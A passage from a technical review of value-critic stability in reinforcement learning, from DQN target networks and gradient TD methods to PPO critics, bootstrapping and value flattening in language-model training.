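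They concluded that overestimation had caused the instability in those two games. The 2018 experiments suggest that it is only part of the explanation. One method tested, "inverse" double Q-learning, chooses the action with the fixed copy but takes its value from the network in training. This reduces overestimation without the other benefit of a target network, and it lowered the rate of soft divergence from 61% to 33%. The two versions that took their values from the copy diverged even less often. The choice of data also mattered, since strong prioritisation raised the rate from 2% to 23% even for ordinary double Q-learning.

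Overestimation may also help explain the result for network size, since under double Q-learning the rate of instability was about 10% at every size. In a small demonstration from 2015, a more flexible curve fitted all the sampled points exactly but had larger errors between them, so the maximum over ten such curves was further above the true value.

One of the two networks in Double DQN is an old copy of the other, so they are not independent. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) found in *Deep Double Q-learning* that Double DQN still overestimated in 56 of 57 games. They trained two sets of estimates that bootstrap from each other but share most of one network. This reduced overestimation in 42 games and raised the typical score by 31%. Two fully separate networks reduced overestimation much further, often to the point of underestimation, but raised the score by only 23%. Giving each separate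 network its own replay buffer lowered the estimates again and made play substantially worse. Reducing bias does not necessarily improve the policy, because each of these changes also affects how well the networks learn.

### Target networks

DQN's target network is a copy of the main network that is replaced periodically. Its basic purpose is to keep the targets fixed between replacements, so that training is ordinary regression during that time. An update that accidentally raises the value of the next state then doesn't immediately raise the target. Many newer algorithms instead move the copy a small fraction of the way towards the main network at every step.

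But the copy eventually changes. In the two-state example, a target network only slows the divergence, because even a perfect refit to each new set of targets does not prevent it.

Lee (2026), in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning*, shows when the method does succeed. Updating the copy at every step gives ordinary Q-learning, while updating it at very long intervals amounts to refitting the critic completely each time. Lee proves that if complete refitting is stable, linear Q-learning converges to the exact solution of the refitting equation whenever the interval is long enough, or when the copy is updated continuously but slowly enough.

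The action with the highest estimate can change from one refit to the next, so the error gets multiplied by different matrices at different times. Lee's stability condition is demanding because it requires the errors to shrink in the long run for every possible order of these matrices. The proof also assumes that the features are not redundant, the step size is small enough and the data include every action in every state. It treats average updates first, and random samples require a further analysis of the noise.

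Target networks can turn an unstable update into a stable one, but they don't help if complete refitting would itself diverge. This reconciles two statements that seem to conflict. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) warns that target networks do not stabilise linear critics with off-policy data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a 2023 result that a long enough interval between target updates can stabilise even nonlinear, off-policy learning. According to Lee, that result requires additional regularity and conditioning assumptions.

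Truncating the estimates at a hard limit gives a broader guarantee. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) describes a version of linear Q-learning with a target network and truncation that is provably stable, up to an error that depends on how well the critic can represent the values. The estimates can still be wrong within the allowed range.

A target network requires memory for a second copy of the critic, and it slows learning because new information reaches the targets only when the copy changes.

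### Changing the update rule

Ordinary TD learning changes the current estimate and treats the target as if it were fixed, although the target depends on the same weights. Baird's residual-gradient method takes both into account. It performs gradient descent on half the squared TD error:

$$w\leftarrow w-\alpha\,\delta\,\big(\gamma\nabla V(s')-\nabla V(s)\big),\qquad \delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

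In the two-state example, this always shrinks the weight. The method has trouble when the next state is random, because the average squared TD error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the target. Only the average error measures whether the estimate is right, but training can also lower the variance by making the values of the possible next states more alike.

Suppose state A leads to B or C with equal probability, with $\gamma=1$. B ends with a reward of 1 and C with a reward of 0. The true values are 0.5 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. Minimising the average squared TD error gives the right value for A but 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. These errors occur even when a table stores a separate value for each state.

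The remedy is to draw two independent next states from the same state. The trainer computes $\delta$ with one and $\nabla V(s')$ with the other, so their product has the right average. A robot usually can't return to exactly the same situation, and stored data typically contain only one continuation. The second draw is easier in text generation, because a trainer can give the model the same partial response and sample another token. Even then, a critic that can't represent the true values generally converges to different values than it would under TD learning.

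Gradient TD methods, which Sutton and colleagues began to develop in 2008, aim for the same solution as linear TD and need only one next state. In the notation of the convergence theorem, the average TD update is $b-Aw$. With $C$ now standing for the matrix $\Phi^\top D\Phi$, these methods minimise

$$J(w)=(b-Aw)^\top C^{-1}(b-Aw).$$

$J$ is zero at the TD solution, where $Aw=b$. Gradient descent on $J$ multiplies the remaining error by $I-\alpha A^\top C^{-1}A$, up to a constant factor in the step size. If $A$ is invertible, $A^\top C^{-1}A$ is positive definite even when $A$ has eigenvalues with the wrong sign, so off-policy data can no longer make the error grow if the step size is small enough.

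A second set of weights estimates $C^{-1}(b-Aw)$ by learning to predict the TD error from the features of the state. Because these weights average over many past transitions, they replace the second draw. They also need their own step size, which makes the method harder to tune.

Convergence can be slow. In the two-state problem, $A$ is a single number, and if it is close to zero, its square is even closer. In *Baird Counterexample is Solved*, Yao (2023) notes that gradient TD methods prevent divergence on Baird's star problem but converge very slowly, and reports that a newer variant converges quickly.

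Emphatic TD keeps the ordinary TD update and changes how much each one counts. Sutton, Mahmood and White (2015), in *An Emphatic Approach to the Problem of Off-policy Temporal-Difference Learning*, showed that this makes the average linear update stable with off-policy data, using one set of weights and one step size. In the simplest version, a state that appears in the data with frequency $d(s')$ gets the total weight

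$$f(s')=d(s')+\gamma\sum_s f(s)P(s,s').$$

The sum measures the weight $s'$ gets as the next state in other states' targets. The weight on each state's own updates therefore always exceeds $\gamma$ times its weight in targets, which is enough to restore the inequality behind the on-policy theorem. In the two-state problem with equal visits and $\gamma=0.99$, state 1 would get 0.5% of the total weight, well below the 4% at which the estimates start to diverge. *On Convergence of Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) proves that the algorithm itself converges with linear critics.

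To compute these weights from sampled data, the trainer divides each action's probability under the policy of interest by its probability under the policy that produced the data, then multiplies the ratios together. Over a long sequence, the product can become enormous. If each of 500 tokens is 5% more probable under the policy of interest, the product is about 40 billion. *A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning* (Ghiassian, Rafiee and Sutton, 2017) found that on Mountain Car, a small control problem in which a weak car has to get up a hill, emphatic TD reached a lower final error than ordinary TD but learned significantly more slowly from off-policy data.

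Recent proofs extend the guarantees for linear critics to eligibility traces, which implement the mixture parameter $\lambda$ by keeping a running memory of recent features. *The ODE Method for Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning with Markovian Noise* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2025) proves a general stability theorem that applies to off-policy algorithms with traces. *Convergence of Two-Timescale Markovian Stochastic Approximations with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that TDC, a gradient TD method, converges with traces. Earlier proofs for TDC with traces covered only versions that force the weights back into a bounded region.

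### Normalising the network

A simpler approach is to add LayerNorm to the critic and leave the update mostly unchanged. LayerNorm shifts and rescales a layer's outputs to have a mean of zero and a fixed spread. If it comes just before the final layer, it limits the size of the features that layer receives, whatever the input. The value estimates can then become very large only if the final layer's weights do.

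In *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning*, Gallici, Fellows and colleagues (2024) prove convergence for temporal difference learning with LayerNorm, without a target network or replay buffer. They split the possible instability into one part caused by off-policy data and another caused by the network's nonlinearity. With LayerNorm, the nonlinear part shrinks towards zero as the layer gets wider.

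LayerNorm limits the off-policy part but does not remove it. If a small change in the final weights alters the current estimate by $x$ and the next state's estimate by $y$, the destabilising effect is $\gamma xy-x^2$, which is at most $\gamma^2y^2/4$. LayerNorm limits $y$ for every state, so the effect is bounded no matter which policy produced the data. A penalty that pulls the final weights towards zero ($\ell^2$ regularisation) can then cancel what remains. For typical activation functions, the penalty's strength must be slightly above $\gamma^2/4$, or about 0.25.

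The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The network has one hidden layer, whose width exceeds some finite threshold that the theorem does not specify.
- All the weights stay within fixed bounds.
- The activation functions are smooth, which excludes the standard ReLU.
- The step sizes shrink towards zero at a suitable rate, and $\gamma$ is below 1.

It guarantees convergence to a point where the average update is zero, but the values there may still be inaccurate. The penalty also adds error by pulling the estimates towards zero.

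Experiments support the mechanism beyond these conditions. On Baird's star problem, LayerNorm contributed most to stability, but the critic became stable only when a small penalty was added. Gallici and colleagues found LayerNorm sufficient by itself in all their other environments. Their Q-learning agent had no target network and learned from fresh data. On Atari it matched the median score of Rainbow, a much more complicated descendant of DQN, although the agent needed somewhat more data. It reached the same final performance with a replay buffer of a million moves, so its stability did not depend on fresh data alone. It performed best with $\lambda=0.65$, significantly better than with one-step targets.

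Transformers usually normalise their activations just before the output layer, so a critic built from a language model already has part of this protection. The theorem doesn't cover such a network, which has many layers and uses attention.

### What the guarantees cover

The newest result for neural networks is in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD* (Settai, Kozuno and Ito, 2026), which studies a network with one hidden layer in the limit of infinitely many neurons. Unlike earlier analyses that keep the weights near their starting point, this one lets the network learn new features. The paper proves that the whole distribution of the network's weights converges when training adds random noise to the weights and penalizes their size.

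Their condition compares the rate at which the network would settle if its targets were fixed with the rate at which changes in the network move the targets. If the first rate is higher, the network converges exponentially to a single solution. The same argument works for an off-policy form of Q-learning that rewards randomness in the policy.

The noise and the penalty bias the result. If the network can represent the true values, the error is at most

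$$\sqrt{\frac{\tau}{1-\gamma}\,K},$$

where $\tau$ is the noise level and $K$ measures how far the ideal weights are from the distribution that the noise and penalty favour. The bound becomes infinite as $\gamma$ approaches 1, the usual setting for language models. The proof also assumes continuous time and exact average updates, so it gives no guarantee for a finite network that learns in steps from sampled data.

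In practice, developers of off-policy agents use methods that these theorems only partly cover. *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization* (2025) describes target networks as the standard way to stabilise the critic in soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm for robot control. A newer algorithm, CrossQ, replaces them with batch normalisation, which rescales activations using statistics from a batch of data. Researchers are also extending gradient TD to deep networks, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Gradient Eligibility Traces* (2025).

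With linear critics and off-policy data, gradient and emphatic TD provably converge under fairly mild conditions, while convergence proofs for target networks need stronger conditions. None of these theorems guarantees that a finite transformer critic will converge when it bootstraps, even with on-policy data. The Atari experiments show that longer returns, separate target networks and normalisation usually keep the estimates within a plausible range, but the networks in those experiments were small. The DQN that van Hasselt and colleagues tested in 2015 had about 1.5 million parameters, while critics for language models often have billions.

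## Does the critic in PPO learn from its own predictions?

That depends on $\lambda$. PPO trains its critic towards the target $\hat G_t=\hat A_t+V_{\phi_{\text{old}}}(s_t)$. Suppose that $\gamma=1$, the only reward $R$ comes at the end, and the model writes $n$ more tokens after reaching state $s_t$. The target is then

$$\hat G_t=(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\lambda^{k-1}\,V_{\phi_{\text{old}}}(s_{t+k})+\lambda^{n-1}R.$$

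At $\lambda=1$, the target is just $R$, so the critic learns only from observed outcomes. At any lower $\lambda$, the target also includes the critic's own estimates for later states of the same response. PPO holds these estimates fixed while it trains on a batch, so they act like a target network that changes at every iteration.

PPO uses $\lambda$ twice, once for the critic's targets and once for the policy's advantages, and the two values can differ. Only the critic's $\lambda$ determines whether the critic bootstraps. A lower $\lambda$ for the policy lets the critic's errors bias the policy update, but it doesn't put them into the critic's next targets.

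### A two-token example

The following example is invented. A response has two tokens and always earns a reward of 0. The critic has one weight, $w$, and the states before the two tokens have features 1 and 2, so $V(s_1)=w$ and $V(s_2)=2w$. The critic's target is $2(1-\lambda)w$ at $s_1$ and 0 at $s_2$.

The trainer freezes these targets and refits the weight by least squares, counting errors at $s_2$ $p$ times as heavily as errors at $s_1$. The new weight $w'$ minimises $(w'-2(1-\lambda)w)^2+p\,(2w')^2$, which gives

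$$w'=\frac{2(1-\lambda)}{1+4p}\,w.$$

Every response passes through both states once, so on-policy training has $p=1$. The weight then shrinks to at most 40% of its previous size each round, and at $\lambda=1$ a single refit brings it to the correct value of zero. The weight can grow only if $\lambda$ is below one half and $s_2$ counts less than a quarter as much as $s_1$ in the fit.

The threshold of one half applies only because the response is so short. If the second state is followed by 99 more with the same feature, the target at $s_1$ becomes $2(1-\lambda^{100})w$, or about $1.99w$ at $\lambda=0.95$. Then $w$ grows if each later state is weighted less than about 1.2% as heavily as $s_1$ in the fit. If all states are weighted equally, $w$ still shrinks by about 20% per refit. In long responses, a $\lambda$ of 0.95 therefore prevents divergence only if the trainer also updates the later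 states often enough.

The example leaves out most of what makes a real critic hard to analyse. A transformer critic has billions of weights, takes partial steps towards its targets and changes its features as it learns, and the policy changes during training too. Because the reward is always zero, the example also can't show a critic whose predictions stay within the possible range but which learns almost nothing about the outcome.

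### How the final reward fades

The target formula gives the final reward a weight of $\lambda^{n-1}$. At $\lambda=0.95$, this weight halves about every 14 tokens. A thousand tokens before the last state, it is $0.95^{1000}$, or about $5\times10^{-23}$, so the target there is effectively an average of the critic's own estimates, mostly for the next few dozen states.

The outcome can still influence value estimates at early tokens indirectly, as later estimates improve and then serve as targets for earlier ones. But each round of training carries this influence back only about 20 tokens on average, so crossing 1,000 tokens takes roughly 50 rounds, and the policy changes in the meantime.

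Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, call this reward signal decay. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on competition mathematics, where models reason at length before answering. With PPO's usual settings, responses became much shorter soon after training began, and accuracy fell.

Yuan and colleagues traced the shortening of responses to the critic's starting weights, which came from a reward model. A reward model is trained to score finished responses and tends to give unfinished text a lower score. A critic with the same weights therefore gives estimates that rise as the response gets longer, which makes the TD errors positive whether or not the answer is right. If the estimate rises by 0.01 per token, for example, GAE with $\lambda=0.95$ gives tokens far from the end an advantage of about 0.2. The bias was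 largest for the earliest tokens. They argue that this bias made the model favour short responses, although the answer-checking program did not score length.

Their method, value-calibrated PPO (VC-PPO), makes two changes. Before reinforcement learning starts, it trains the critic on the observed returns of a fixed policy. It then keeps the critic's $\lambda$ at 1 and uses a lower $\lambda$ for the policy. The table gives accuracy on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for school students, with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

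| Method | Critic's λ | Policy's λ | AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.95 | 5.6% |
| GRPO | no critic | no critic | 35.8% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.9 | 34.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.95 | 41.3% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 0.99 | 41.9% |
| VC-PPO | 1 | 1 | 29.4% |

With a limit of 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. Accuracy also depended on how long the critic was pretrained. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, it was 20.6% with 50 steps of pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the critic overfits if pretraining goes on too long.

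These results don't isolate the harm from bootstrapped critic targets. The paper's ablation "without decoupled GAE" has exactly the same AIME scores as the run with $\lambda=1$ for both networks. It therefore probably measures the harm from noisier policy advantages, and no run combines a pretrained critic with bootstrapped targets.

The paper also argues that GAE can use any value function without adding bias to the policy gradient, but this holds only when the policy's $\lambda$ is 1.

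A follow-up from the same company supplies a more direct comparison. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, kept both changes and added five others, including a policy $\lambda$ that depends on the response length $l$:

$$\lambda_{\text{policy}}=1-\frac{1}{\alpha l}.$$

With $\alpha=0.05$, the advantage is computed over about the next 5% of the response, whatever the response's length. The full method scored 60% on AIME 2024, while plain PPO scored 5%. Without critic pretraining the score was 11%, and without the length-dependent $\lambda$ it was 45%. Without a separate $\lambda$ of 1 for the critic it was 33%, a loss that *VAPO* attributes to the fading reward. Three runs of the full method all peaked at 60–61%, and none crashed.

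### A critic that fits its own targets

If the targets consist mostly of the critic's earlier estimates, the critic can fit them closely without predicting the outcome. Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026) observed this in *Best Practice Critic Optimization* while changing one part of PPO at a time. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. A sound method should reach a reward of nearly 1 on such a set, so a failure suggests a problem with the training method.

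Some PPO collapses are not caused by bootstrapping. Plain PPO's training reward rose and then collapsed even at $\lambda=1$, where the critic does not bootstrap. Qi and colleagues made training stable at this setting by changing the clipping rule to limit the absolute change in a token's probability. Standard PPO limits the relative change, so a rare token can reach the limit after a tiny absolute change, while a common one can change much more.

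Lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 for both networks made training unstable again. The critic now gave values outside the range from 0 to 1, although every reward was either 0 or 1. This is soft divergence, as in the Atari experiments. Qi and colleagues then made such values impossible by passing the critic's raw output $z$ through

$$V=R_{\min}+(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\Big(\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan z\Big).$$

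The extreme values disappeared and the training reward could approach 1, but the bound doesn't make the estimates accurate. With $\lambda=0.99$, the critic's explained variance, measured against its bootstrapped targets, quickly rose to nearly 1 while policy training remained unstable.

Suppose a critic predicts 0.9 at every token of a wrong response and 0.1 at every token of a correct one, and both responses are 10,000 tokens long. The bootstrapped target nearly equals the critic's own estimate at almost every token, so the explained variance against those targets is about 0.97. The explained variance against the actual outcomes is −2.24. Someone who saw only the first number on a training chart would think the critic was excellent, even though it ranks the two responses in the wrong order.

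Setting the critic's $\lambda$ to 1 and leaving the policy's at 0.99 made the reward more stable and sped up convergence. The explained variance also became a useful measure, because it now compared the estimates with observed outcomes.

The next change was to stop rescaling the advantages in each batch to a standard deviation of 1. Near the end of training, almost every response is correct and the true advantages are small, so rescaling them amplifies noise. Without rescaling, the training reward was similar but accuracy on new problems was better. Showing the reference answer to the critic, but not to the policy, sped up learning on this small set but also caused overfitting sooner.

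The last change was the length-dependent $\lambda$ from VAPO. A fixed policy $\lambda$ of 0.99 fitted the training problems fastest, but accuracy on AIME 2025 peaked early and then fell. With $\lambda=1$, accuracy didn't decline this way, but learning was slower. The length-dependent version with $\alpha=0.4$ gave the best compromise.

Qi and colleagues then tested the method on about 40,000 problems. Removing the bound on the critic's output slowed learning and lowered AIME accuracy in this test too, even though the critic no longer bootstrapped. On a model with 30 billion parameters, they compared the complete method with one that used observed-outcome targets and a length-dependent $\lambda$ but lacked the bound and still rescaled the advantages. The comparison method stopped improving on AIME 2025 after about 100 steps, while the complete method continued to improve, so observed-outcome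 targets alone were not enough to sustain improvement.

### How much the policy still relies on the critic

Even when the critic learns only from outcomes, its estimates can dominate the policy update. Under the length-dependent rule, the final reward has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ in the first token's advantage, as Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, point out. With VAPO's setting this is only about two parts in a billion. Later methods give the reward a much larger share:

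| Method | Policy's λ | Weight of final reward at first token |
|---|---|---|
| VAPO | α = 0.05 | 0.000000002 |
| Best Practice Critic Optimization | α = 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Single-rollout asynchronous optimization | α = 1.5 | 0.51 |

The method in the last row comes from Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*.

A little bootstrapping in the policy's advantages often helps. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) compared policy $\lambda$ values of 1 and 0.99988 on a set of reasoning tasks. The lower value clearly improved the reward, though with only two runs per setting. It gives the final reward a weight of about 0.4 at the start of an 8,192-token response. The paper notes that many earlier comparisons tested $\lambda=1$ only against values so low that the final reward had almost no weight.

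Larger batches can't remove the bias that heavier bootstrapping adds. In mathematics training by Wei and colleagues, GRPO overtook PPO with $\alpha=0.1$ once batches reached about 1,000 responses, but it only matched PPO with $\alpha=0.5$ or 1.5. The critic learned from observed outcomes in every case, so the difference came from how much the policy relied on the critic.

### How off-policy is the data?

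PPO's data are somewhat off-policy because PPO makes several updates with each batch. The plain PPO baseline in *VAPO* generated 8,192 responses at a time and made one update with each group of 512, so the policy had changed 15 times before the last update.

Many developers now accept a longer delay between generating a response and training on it, because generation is slow. *PEARL* (2026) reports that generation took 81.8% of the running time when an 8-billion-parameter model learned to fix software bugs, even with four times as many processors for generation as for training. Asynchronous systems generate and train at the same time, so some responses come from a policy that is many updates old. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the generator pauses partway through a response, loads new weights and continues, so a single response can contain tokens from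 several versions of the policy.

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, tested delays of 8 to 64 training steps. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, tested a critic-free method with delays of up to 128 steps. The second study found that old responses can have extreme probability ratios between the new and old policies, so a few responses dominate the update.

Even without any delay, the software that generates text and the software that trains the model may give the same token slightly different probabilities from the same weights. Trainers can correct for this mismatch and for the delay with separate ratios, but that requires the exact older policy, which is impractical when the weights change during a response. Hou and colleagues instead record each token's probability when the model generates it and compare that with its current probability. In their mathematics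 runs, a token had no effect on the policy update if the ratio between the two was outside 0.7 to 6.

Training the critic on old responses doesn't necessarily cause the imbalance that made the two-token example diverge. If the critic trains on every token of each response, every later state that supplies an estimate also gets its own update. The data are then on-policy for the older policy that generated them. This also holds for a mix of responses from several older policies, because each state contains all the text so far, and the mixture behaves like a single policy with averaged probabilities. As long as that mixture stays fixed, the on-policy theorem for linear critics applies even with bootstrapping. Neural critics have no such guarantee. Dropping some tokens from the critic's training could also cause the imbalance.

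The case is simpler when the targets are observed outcomes. Suppose an older policy completed "40" correctly as "408" six times in ten and the current one does so nine times in ten. A critic trained on the old responses learns the older policy's value of 0.6 instead of the current policy's 0.9. This error is no larger than the change in the policy, and it can't compound because later targets don't depend on the critic's output.

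Correcting the targets for the policy's change can bring bootstrapping back, even at $\lambda=1$. Hu and colleagues multiply each TD error by a clipped ratio $\bar\rho$ of the token's new probability to its old one. For a response with two tokens left, the target becomes

$$V_1+\bar\rho_1(V_2-V_1)+\bar\rho_2(R-V_2)=(1-\bar\rho_1)V_1+(\bar\rho_1-\bar\rho_2)V_2+\bar\rho_2R.$$

If both ratios are 1, the target is $R$. If they are 1.2 and 0.9, the target is $-0.2V_1+0.3V_2+0.9R$, which includes two of the critic's own estimates. Hu and colleagues prove that, for any $\lambda$, a table of values under repeated exact updates still converges to the values of a policy roughly between the old and new ones. Any divergence would therefore have to involve function approximation.

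The correction raised average accuracy from 48.1% to 50.3% in mathematics with a Python tool, and from 40.8% to 44.6% in question answering with a search tool. The search run stayed stable with the correction, while the version without it deteriorated late in training even though it had no bootstrapped targets.

Bootstrapping can also return when an episode is cut short before it reaches a final outcome. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) tested this with an agent that operates a phone. Using the critic's estimate for the missing future reward led to slower learning and lower final success than assuming that reward was zero.

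Hou and colleagues avoid bootstrapped critic targets and focus on keeping the critic up to date. Their method generates one response per prompt and trains on it as soon as it is finished, whereas GRPO has to wait for the slowest response in each group. With only one response, there is no group average, so the critic has to provide the baseline. They pretrain the critic on a large amount of data and then update it twice for every policy update.

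With two critic updates per policy update, a 30-billion-parameter model that could use Python for mathematics scored 97.3% on AIME 2025 and 74.8% on BeyondAIME, a harder set, compared with 95.0% and 69.8% with one update. The more frequent updates also gave a clearly higher explained variance after about 400 steps. Training with the method remained stable for about 1,000 steps, whereas VAPO collapsed after about 90 and ordinary GRPO after about 160. GRPO became stable once it also ignored tokens whose probabilities had changed too much. Since GRPO has no critic, its collapse can't have come from value estimates.

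In early experiments, however, the critic's gradients were much larger than the policy's, mainly in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the text. Hou and colleagues froze those layers and trained the rest, which made the gradients smaller and smoother. Without the freeze, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 97.3% to 90.6%, although accuracy on BeyondAIME barely changed.

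## Why are critics inaccurate even when they learn only from observed outcomes?

Critics still make large errors at $\lambda=1$, where their targets are observed rewards that are right on average and contain none of the critic's own errors. The network may be unable to represent the values (capacity), the training data may contain too few independent outcomes (data), or training may fail to find a good fit even when the network and the data allow one (optimisation).

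### Checking a critic against sampled continuations

Researchers check a critic by comparing its predictions with success rates measured from sampled continuations. If the true value is $q$, the success rate over $n$ continuations has a standard error of $\sqrt{q(1-q)/n}$. With 256 continuations, the standard error is at most 0.031, which is small enough to detect an error of 0.1 in a single prediction but not an error of 0.02.

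*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this kind, which measured the success rate from each reasoning step by running 256 continuations. The main analysis used the 7-billion-parameter model DeepSeekMath on competition mathematics problems. The researchers had tuned $\lambda$ between 0.95 and 1 and chosen 1, so the critic did not bootstrap. Few of the critic's predictions were within 0.05 of the measured success rate at first, and the share rose to only about 65% during training. The critic often gave high values to states with little chance of success and low values to promising ones. Its accuracy at picking the best of five possible next steps from the same state stayed close to chance (20%) for most of training.

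Yet the critics' explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, which would normally suggest that they were well trained. A critic can reach a high explained variance just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones. Suppose half the problems have an average value of 0.9 and half 0.1, and the values of states within each problem have a standard deviation of 0.15. A critic that predicts only each problem's average explains 88% of the variance in the true values, but it can't rank two steps in the same solution.

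The critic's errors also grew as the solution went on. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the critic can rely on memorization, while later steps vary more. Consistent with this explanation, PPO diverged when they raised the sampling temperature to 1.0, which makes responses more diverse.

VinePPO has no critic and instead estimates the value of each step by averaging the rewards of nine fresh continuations. Of these estimates, 70–90% were within 0.05 of the reference value. The extra sampling made each iteration up to twice as slow for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to five times as slow for a smaller one. VinePPO still reached PPO's best accuracy in about two thirds of the time PPO took on the larger model and one third on the smaller.

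A more accurate baseline explains only part of that gain. At $\lambda=1$, PPO's advantage is the outcome of one response minus the critic's estimate, so it would be noisy even with a perfect critic. VinePPO replaces both terms with averages of sampled outcomes, the first from after the step and the second from before it.

*Hista and Numca* (2026) introduces a benchmark that compares value estimates with large-scale sampling across several kinds of reasoning. It reports that PPO critics regularly degenerate into a simple baseline that provides no useful information about individual states.

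### Flat predictions

Li and colleagues studied these errors within individual responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on mathematics problems with $\lambda=1$. They stopped 64 responses at 19 evenly spaced points each. From each point they sampled at least 128 continuations, and up to 256 where the success rate was still too uncertain.

The success rate often rose or fell sharply between neighbouring points, such as when the model found a key step or made a mistake. The critic's predictions hardly moved, and sometimes moved in the opposite direction. Li and colleagues call this value flattening. It occurred throughout training, in both correct and incorrect responses. As training continued, the critic became better at distinguishing correct from incorrect responses, but its predictions varied less within each response.

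They reproduced this flattening in FrozenLake, a small game in which an agent crosses a slippery grid while avoiding holes. The reward is 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, so a square's value is the probability of reaching the goal from it. As they enlarged the grid and kept the training settings fixed, the critic's values became smoother and less accurate. This shows that flattening doesn't require text or a transformer, but it doesn't identify the cause, because a larger grid gives the same network more values to represent and less training for each square.

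### Does the loss function favour flat predictions?

Li and colleagues attribute part of the flattening to the squared-error loss. Suppose the critic predicts $v_1,\dots,v_T$ over a response with final reward $R$, and $\bar v$ is the mean prediction. Each error splits into two parts:

$$v_t-R=(v_t-\bar v)+(\bar v-R).$$

Squaring this and averaging over the response gives

$$\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-R)^2=(\bar v-R)^2+\frac1T\sum_t(v_t-\bar v)^2.$$

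The cross term disappears because the deviations from the mean sum to zero. The first term is the squared difference between the mean prediction and the outcome, and the second is the variance of the predictions within the response. For a correct response with predictions of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the two terms are 0.160 and 0.027. A critic that predicted 0.6 at all three points would have a lower loss on this response, even if 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 were the true values.

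But a critic trains on many responses, and in expectation the loss does not favour flat predictions. At a state with true value $q$, the reward is 1 with probability $q$, so the expected squared error of a prediction $v$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(v-R)^2\big]=(v-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The expected squared error is smallest at $v=q$ for each state separately, however much the true values vary along a response. *Start Classifying* (2026) likewise describes squared error as statistically consistent for the expected return.

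A small example shows how this relates to the variance term. Suppose a prompt has a value of 0.5, and the model's first step leads with equal probability to a state with value 0.9 or one with value 0.1. The table compares the exact critic with one that always predicts 0.5, averaging over the two states in each response.

| Critic | Error of the mean prediction | Variance within the response | Total expected loss |
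|---|---|---|---|
| Exact values | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

The exact critic's variation adds 0.04 to its loss, but the other term falls by 0.12 because the state worth 0.9 usually precedes a reward of 1. So the variance term, though part of the loss, can't explain flattening by itself.

With finite data, almost every state occurs only once, with one outcome, because two responses to the same problem usually diverge within a few words. A critic that fits this data as closely as possible predicts 1 throughout each correct response and 0 throughout each incorrect one, except in the beginnings they share. These predictions are flat within a response but very different between correct and incorrect responses, and the PPO critic moved toward this pattern during training. To learn that a particular step halves the chance of success, the critic has to generalise from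 similar steps in other responses.

Optimisation can make accurate values harder to learn. Neighbouring states differ by one token, and Li and colleagues found that the critic's internal representations of them are very similar, as are the gradients they produce. Each of their batches contained 512 responses of up to 8,192 tokens, which gives up to about four million training positions but only 512 outcomes. The positions within a response mostly change the critic's weights in the same direction.

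A critic with too little capacity would also make flat predictions. If it can't tell a sound step from a subtle mistake, it minimizes squared error by predicting the average outcome across the two for both.

### Training on three states per response

Li and colleagues' remedy, SP³O (sparse proximal policy optimization), applies the critic's loss at only three points in each response (30%, 60% and 90% of the way through). Responses of at least 6,144 tokens get a fourth point at 95%. The critic still estimates a value at every token, and the targets and the policy's objective stay the same.

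To measure whether the predictions rise and fall in the right places, they subtracted each response's mean from both the predictions and the success rates. SP³O reduced the remaining squared error by 36% at the 30% point, 11% at 60% and 21% at 90%. SP³O trains the critic at these points, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere. The comparison also involves two different policies, because each critic had trained alongside its own.

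The policy improved as well. On seven mathematics benchmarks, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 45.6% with SP³O, 37.6% with standard PPO and 39.3% with GRPO. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the averages were 50.5%, 48.5% and 47.9%, respectively. Training on four or eight states per response also worked well, while 16 or 64 gave results close to standard PPO.

The choice of points mattered more than their number. With three points at 20%, 50% and 80% of the way through the response, the smaller model reached 44.7%, but with three random points it reached 36.6%, slightly worse than when training on every token. Neither proposed cause easily explains this difference. The variance term covers only three predictions with random points too. If those points are drawn uniformly, the closest two are on average an eighth of the response apart, or 500 tokens in a response of 4,000, so they are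 hardly near-duplicates.

Part of the benefit seems to come from covering the end of long responses. Without the fourth point, accuracy was 44.1%, and the rate of repetitive output rose from 1.1% to 18.3%.

SP³O also weights all responses roughly equally, whereas the standard loss gives longer responses more weight because they have more tokens. Choosing points at random also does this, so the reweighting alone can't explain the gain. SP³O adds no outcomes and leaves the network unchanged, so it fixes an optimisation problem, but the experiments don't show why these particular points work.

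### Larger critics and critics that reason

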